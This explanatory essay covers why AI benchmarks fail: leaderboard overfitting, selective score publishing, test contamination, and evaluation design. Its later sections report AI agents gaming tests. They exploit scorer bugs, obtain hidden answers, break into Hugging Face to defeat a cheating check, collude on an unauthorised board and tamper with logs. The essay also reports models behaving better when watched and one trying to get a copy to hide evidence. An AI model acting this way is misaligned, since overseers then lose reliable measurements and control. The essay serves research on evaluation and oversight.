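| Measure only that phenomenon | Test separately whether the model notices that a passage lacks the answer |
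| Build a representative set of tasks | Sample deliberately from many situations in which bias could occur |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what an older test got wrong and compare results on both |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions private, for reasons the next section explains |
| Use statistics to compare models | Give a margin of error with each score |
| Analyse the errors | Count how many wrong answers follow the stereotype |
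| Justify the benchmark's validity | Show that the score predicts unfair treatment in real use, such as screening job applications |

The criterion in the last row is the hardest to meet and the most valuable. A low capabilities correlation shows at best that a benchmark measures something other than general ability. Evidence from real use could show that it measures bias. Gathering that evidence would take far more work than running 26 models through a set of questions, which may be why fewer than a third of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

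A checklist can make authors state a definition, but it can't settle which definition is right. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested term. If someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, one benchmark might count a direct answer as harmful because the person could be planning to hurt themselves. Another might count a refusal as a failure because the person could be a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets. Desai and colleagues found this conflict across benchmarks. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests that penalize refusing harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. A developer that reports only one of the two results can therefore make a model look safe when it refuses too much or too little.

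## What happens when the score becomes the target?

A benchmark that measures the right thing at release can stop working later, because people and models adapt to it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes this along with the better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

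On AI benchmarks, Goodhart's law covers at least three different failures. Entrants can tune a method to the test set until the score says little about anything else. Test answers can leak into the data that developers train on, often without anyone intending it. And a model that can run programs and read files may game the test itself. Each failure has its own remedies, all of which cost something. (The Trojan Detection Challenge's evasive track had a simpler fault, since its metric rewarded the wrong thing from the start.)

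### Why repeated submissions reveal hidden answers

Suppose a hidden test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant who guesses at random will usually score between 49% and 51%. If she scores 50.8%, she learns that these guesses match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, a hint that would be useless on any other set of questions. But if she submits many times and uses each score to adjust her next guesses, the hints add up, and her score can climb well above 50% without her learning anything about the subject.

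Most entrants do a milder version of this by accident. A team tries a hundred small changes to its model and keeps the ones that raise the score. Some of those changes help only with the particular questions in the benchmark.

The size of the problem depends on whether the entrant sees her scores along the way. Imagine first that she writes *k* submissions before she sees any score, and that the test has *n* questions. For a single submission, the chance that its score is more than ε away from its true accuracy is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). For *k* submissions, the chance that at least one is that far off is at most *k* times as large:

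P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Because *n* and ε are inside the exponential and *k* is outside it, a slightly larger ε offsets a much larger *k*, so the error grows only like √((log k)/n). With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, this is √(6.9/10,000), or about 0.026. Even the luckiest of 1,000 submissions will probably look only two or three percentage points better than it is.

The calculation fails once she can see her earlier scores, because her next submission then depends on the hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that the error on an ordinary leaderboard can then grow like √(k/n). With the same numbers, this is √(1,000/10,000), or about 0.32, so a score could be wrong by about 32 points. This figure and the earlier 2.6 points both leave out constant factors, and the larger one assumes an entrant who is deliberately exploiting the scores. To get the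 adaptive error back down to 2.6 points, the organisers would need more than 1.4 million questions.

### The Ladder

Kaggle has long protected its contests by limiting how often teams can submit and by splitting the hidden test in two. One part sets the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other decides the final ranking. This protects the final ranking, but teams can still overfit to the public leaderboard.

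Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that gives entrants less information. It follows a simple rule:

1. The organisers choose a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, they compare its error rate with the best one announced so far.
3. If the new error rate is lower by more than one step, they announce it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise they repeat the old figure.

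Suppose a team's best announced error rate is 20%. It submits a model that gets 19.6% wrong, and the leaderboard still shows 20%. Its next model gets 18.7% wrong, more than a point better than 20%, so the leaderboard shows 19%.

With a step of one point, the announced figure can change only about 100 times, however many models the team submits. Every other submission gets the same uninformative reply, so the team can't collect small hints. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most on the order of ((log k)/n)^(1/3), which is about 0.09 in the example, again ignoring constants. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √((log k)/n), which is the earlier figure of 0.026. The Ladder may not be the best possible rule, but its guarantee is far better than 0.32.

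They also tried it on real entries, using a version that sets its own step size with a test of statistical significance. They recalculated the rankings for 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest in which 200 teams predicted photo quality. Only a few of the top ten places changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The Ladder's drawback is that teams get no credit for small but real improvements and don't find out about them. It also works less well against someone with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed to keep the error at a given level grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A plain cap, such as the Trojan Detection Challenge's limit of five submissions on the final test set, is easier to explain, but people can also get around it with extra accounts.

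### Overfitting was rarer than theory allowed

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning models to the same public test images without limit for almost ten years, and many people expected the scores to be badly inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, copying the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded at around the same time, and gave hired workers the original labelling instructions.

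Accuracy on the new tests fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 photographs, which kept the margin of error to about one point, so chance can't explain the drop. But the models' ranking hardly changed.

| ImageNet model | Accuracy on the old test | Accuracy on the new test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
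| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, since their designers had the most previous results to learn from. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models almost regained their original scores.

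Rebecca Roelofs and others then looked at about a hundred Kaggle contests, which offer a cleaner comparison because the public and private parts of each test come from the same source. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which raises general concerns about unreliable evaluation, calls the finding deeply surprising.

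Blum and Hardt had already suggested an explanation. Researchers who use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are more or less following the Ladder rule without knowing it. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related idea with AI agents that do machine learning research. They propose that successful methods are usually short lists of familiar choices, such as a standard network design and training schedule, which leave little room to store hidden answers.

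In one experiment, an agent developed a model while watching its test scores. A new agent then received only the training data and a description of the method no longer than 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The new agent largely matched the first agent's results across eight datasets. In another experiment, agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, a stricter version of the Ladder. They did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. If this holds for people, organisers could withhold most of the feedback they now give without slowing participants down.

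The results changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents scored more than 10% better on the test data than on fresh data. Ordinary benchmarks therefore seem to have a good record partly because entrants don't try very hard to exploit them.

The Kaggle study has a similar limitation. Kaggle ranks entrants on the private part of the test, so a team gains nothing by inflating its public score. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when teams are rewarded for their public scores.

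### When companies choose which score to publish

For companies that sell language models, a high public score is almost a reward in itself. Chatbot Arena became the best-known ranking of these models by letting anyone type a request, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating similar to a chess player's. The ranking should be hard to overfit because there is no answer key to leak and users write new requests every day.

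Singh and colleagues examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. No academic laboratory tested any, apparently because only some developers knew they could.

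A company can gain from hiding its lower ratings even if all its versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was due to chance. A company allowed to hide the lower rating would still have moved up four places.

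Entering more copies increases the chance that one gets a high rating by luck. If 27 versions were equally good and had the same margin of error, the highest-rated one would on average score about 20 points above its true rating. Meta's versions presumably differed, so its choice would have reflected some real differences in what voters liked as well as luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, they received ratings of 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

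Private testing also gives companies data, because every version they enter collects users' requests, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a fixed amount of training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test made from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The model had overfitted to the kind of requests the Arena receives, even though the questions change every day.

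Most of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and began the study after noticing that its model appeared less often than its rivals'. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because it would work on any leaderboard that has a margin of error and lets companies withdraw scores. The researchers propose that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, say, three private versions at a time. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out an unfinished model. If every score were published, companies would probably do less of that, and fewer models would appear on the Arena before release.

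Safety leaderboards should be at least as strict. If a developer could test 27 versions of a model for resistance to attacks and publish only the best result, the model would look safer than it is, and customers relying on that result could be harmed.

### Test answers in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of internet text, which include many published tests and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and a developer can cause it without trying to.

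SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. It contains 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, and a model must fix each one well enough to pass hidden tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, after three experts had checked each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers routinely quoted scores on it when launching models. OpenAI also tracked such abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection, so an error in the score could affect a safety decision.

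By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To investigate, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that one of its older models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. Others checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests also covered two more.

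Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model with no inside knowledge might therefore have struggled to score much above 84%, and the leading models were already close to that. The ceiling could be even lower, because OpenAI did not audit the problems that its model usually solved.

OpenAI also found that models had prior knowledge of some problems. It used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem's text. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to a feature that the problem did not mention but the project later released.

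The leak and the faulty tests made each other worse, because a programmer who solves a problem correctly but picks a different function name fails, whereas a model that remembers the original fix passes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI competes with the companies whose models it questioned, but Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

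The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, did no better. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

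If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests accepted incomplete work. To pass the others, the model must have guessed or remembered a requirement it hadn't been given. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one programmer's audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That roughly agrees with OpenAI's estimate, which also counts the tasks that were too easy.

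### Private and refreshed tests

The obvious way to protect against leaks is to keep the test private. OpenAI now favours unpublished benchmarks that experts write from scratch, with trained people marking the answers, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could audit SWE-bench Pro because they could read the tasks, but outsiders can't check a private benchmark such as the Agent Red Teaming leaderboard at all.

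Keeping the answers secret may not make a benchmark last longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that scores no longer separated the models well. Expert-curated benchmarks held up better, but keeping the test data private made no apparent difference. This suggests that an organiser with limited money should spend it on good questions before secrecy. It doesn't show that leaks are harmless, because a benchmark can also saturate when models really improve, and secrecy can't prevent that.

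Organisers can instead replace the questions regularly, but this makes it hard to compare one year's scores with the next. Recht and colleagues carefully copied ImageNet's procedures, yet models scored more than ten points lower on their new test. Organisers therefore have to run the old models again on the new questions, which may be impossible if a company has withdrawn those models.

Some tests can avoid the leak altogether. At the Seoul workshop in July 2026, Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio AI presented a benchmark built on unpublished results from biology experiments (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* summarises the talk). The model reads how an experiment was set up and predicts the result. It can't have memorised the answer, and its prediction can be checked against the real result even when it outperforms the experts who would otherwise mark it. But each question requires a real experiment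 whose owner agrees not to publish the result.

Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder, proposes a different remedy in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He compares contaminated models to students who have prepared for an exam to different degrees. Since nobody can undo the preparation, he would give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, to make the comparison fair. This makes sense for measuring ability but would work badly for many safety tests, because extra training can change whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the tester would then be measuring a model that nobody uses.

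### Models that game the test

Unlike an image classifier, which can only give an answer, an AI agent working on a programming task can also explore the computer it is running on, and may find a way to score highly without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding whatever an automatic scorer accepts, so it is not surprising that models learn to satisfy the scorer. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT gave a harmless example at the Seoul workshop. He asked a coding agent to improve the instructions for a small planning program, and the agent wrote the answer into the instructions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models were copying existing solutions instead of working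 them out.

In June 2026 this behaviour made an important safety measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026) tests models on more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day or so. It estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model obtained hidden material that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

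| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out was not neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

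METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

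### The scorer as the object of an attack

The most serious known case came a month later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had been sharing messages on an unauthorised board.

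noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company's summary of the report, says that about 700 of them took part in the attack and that METR reconstructed the motive as understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. An obvious guess would have been that the agents were after the answers. But according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and some of them tried to tamper with the logs.

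Goodhart's law applied here to its own remedy, the check against cheating. The check had become part of what determined the score, so the agents worked on defeating it. An evaluation that only checked the final answers would have recorded many successes, and the agents would have had less reason to attack anyone. But those successes would have been false, so the check wasn't a mistake. Anyone who adds such a check to a test of powerful agents also has to isolate the test properly and watch it while it runs.

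### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves better when a test seems to be under way can also distort a result without breaking any rule. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

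Lu Wang of the University of Michigan presented more systematic evidence in Seoul. She gave models instructions that conflicted with their apparent values and told them whether they were being monitored. Models complied more often when told they were being watched. The gap grew as the stated chance of being watched rose, so the models seemed to be adjusting to the likelihood of oversight. These scenarios were constructed, and it is harder to know how often models make the same distinction in ordinary use. But a safety benchmark is of little use if a model behaves well only when it recognises the benchmark.

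METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model seems to cheat much less, METR says, it may be more trustworthy or may have learned to avoid detection. Testers can't determine which from an ordinary pre-release test, according to METR, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Few companies will want to give outsiders that access, and outsiders who get it may have to accept limits on what they can publish.

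### Judges that look for cheating

Some benchmarks now use a second AI model as a judge to check runs for cheating. Maksym Andriushchenko, who also helped create the RobustBench leaderboard, described his own, PostTrainBench, in Seoul. It gives an agent a base model (one trained only to predict text) and a fixed amount of computing power, and measures how much the agent improves the model with further training. An agent could cheat by submitting somebody else's finished model as its own. If the judge flags a run, the agent gets only the original base model's score.

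That rule is right for a leaderboard, where the aim is to stop cheats from winning, but it is riskier in a test of dangerous abilities. It resembles METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol its lowest estimate. When a developer is deciding how closely to guard a model, an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake. Publishing all three figures, as METR did, is better for that purpose, even though readers can't rank models by them.

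A judge also depends on an accurate record of what happened. The noze summary reports that 7% of the transcripts examined in the Hugging Face investigation were spoofed, so a judge that read only transcripts would have judged those cases on false evidence.

The danger is greatest if developers use the judge's verdicts in training. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI told the Seoul workshop that penalising a model more heavily when a detector catches it deceiving mostly teaches it to hide the deception. The model may give a plausible justification for cheating, or its internal activity may change so that the detector no longer responds. At some settings, though, the same penalty made the model work honestly where it would otherwise have cheated. Detectors can therefore help in training, but a developer that has trained a model against one needs a different detector to test that model.

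### Benchmarks for cheating

Researchers have recently begun to rank models by how often they cheat. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, whose contributors include Mantas Mazeika of the Trojan Detection Challenge, counts shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats' on tasks* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek were at 75%, and Grok was at 78%.

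Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker shows rather different results. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, with a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and three more OpenAI models behind it. Claude Opus 5.5 is at about 4%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

In both rankings, Claude cheats far less than Grok or Gemini. The rankings appear to differ on OpenAI. If Muse Spark came second on CheatBench with 39%, any OpenAI model in that ranking must have cheated at least that often. The two groups may have tested different versions, and they probably count different things as cheating. METR thinks the wording of a task affects how often models cheat on it, and Mazeika told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes help. A buyer should not put much weight on either figure alone.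 Developers will also be under pressure to improve their place in both rankings, which they can do with a model that cheats less or one that hides its cheating better.

### Retiring a benchmark

When a benchmark can't be repaired, its users can stop reporting it. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and deserves some credit because it had created the benchmark. But retiring a benchmark breaks the record of progress, and users don't yet have years of experience with the replacement's flaws. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro within months of giving it. A developer could also retire a test because a rival is ahead on it, so the decision is more credible with evidence that others can check.

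Ganhotra (2026) asks for that evidence much earlier. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (November 2026, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner part of the benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, a second score that left out the 82 faulty problems would have shown how much of a model's lead came from information it shouldn't have had.

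Audits are expensive. Having six engineers review each of 138 problems takes more than 800 reviews, and the second audit needed more than 1,400. OpenAI thinks AI models now make faults easier to find, and the agents in its second audit caught most of what the engineers did. But the agents were much worse at spotting lenient tests, which they named as the problem in 4.1% of tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. Lenient tests let a model score without doing the work, so for now organisers have to pay people to look for them.
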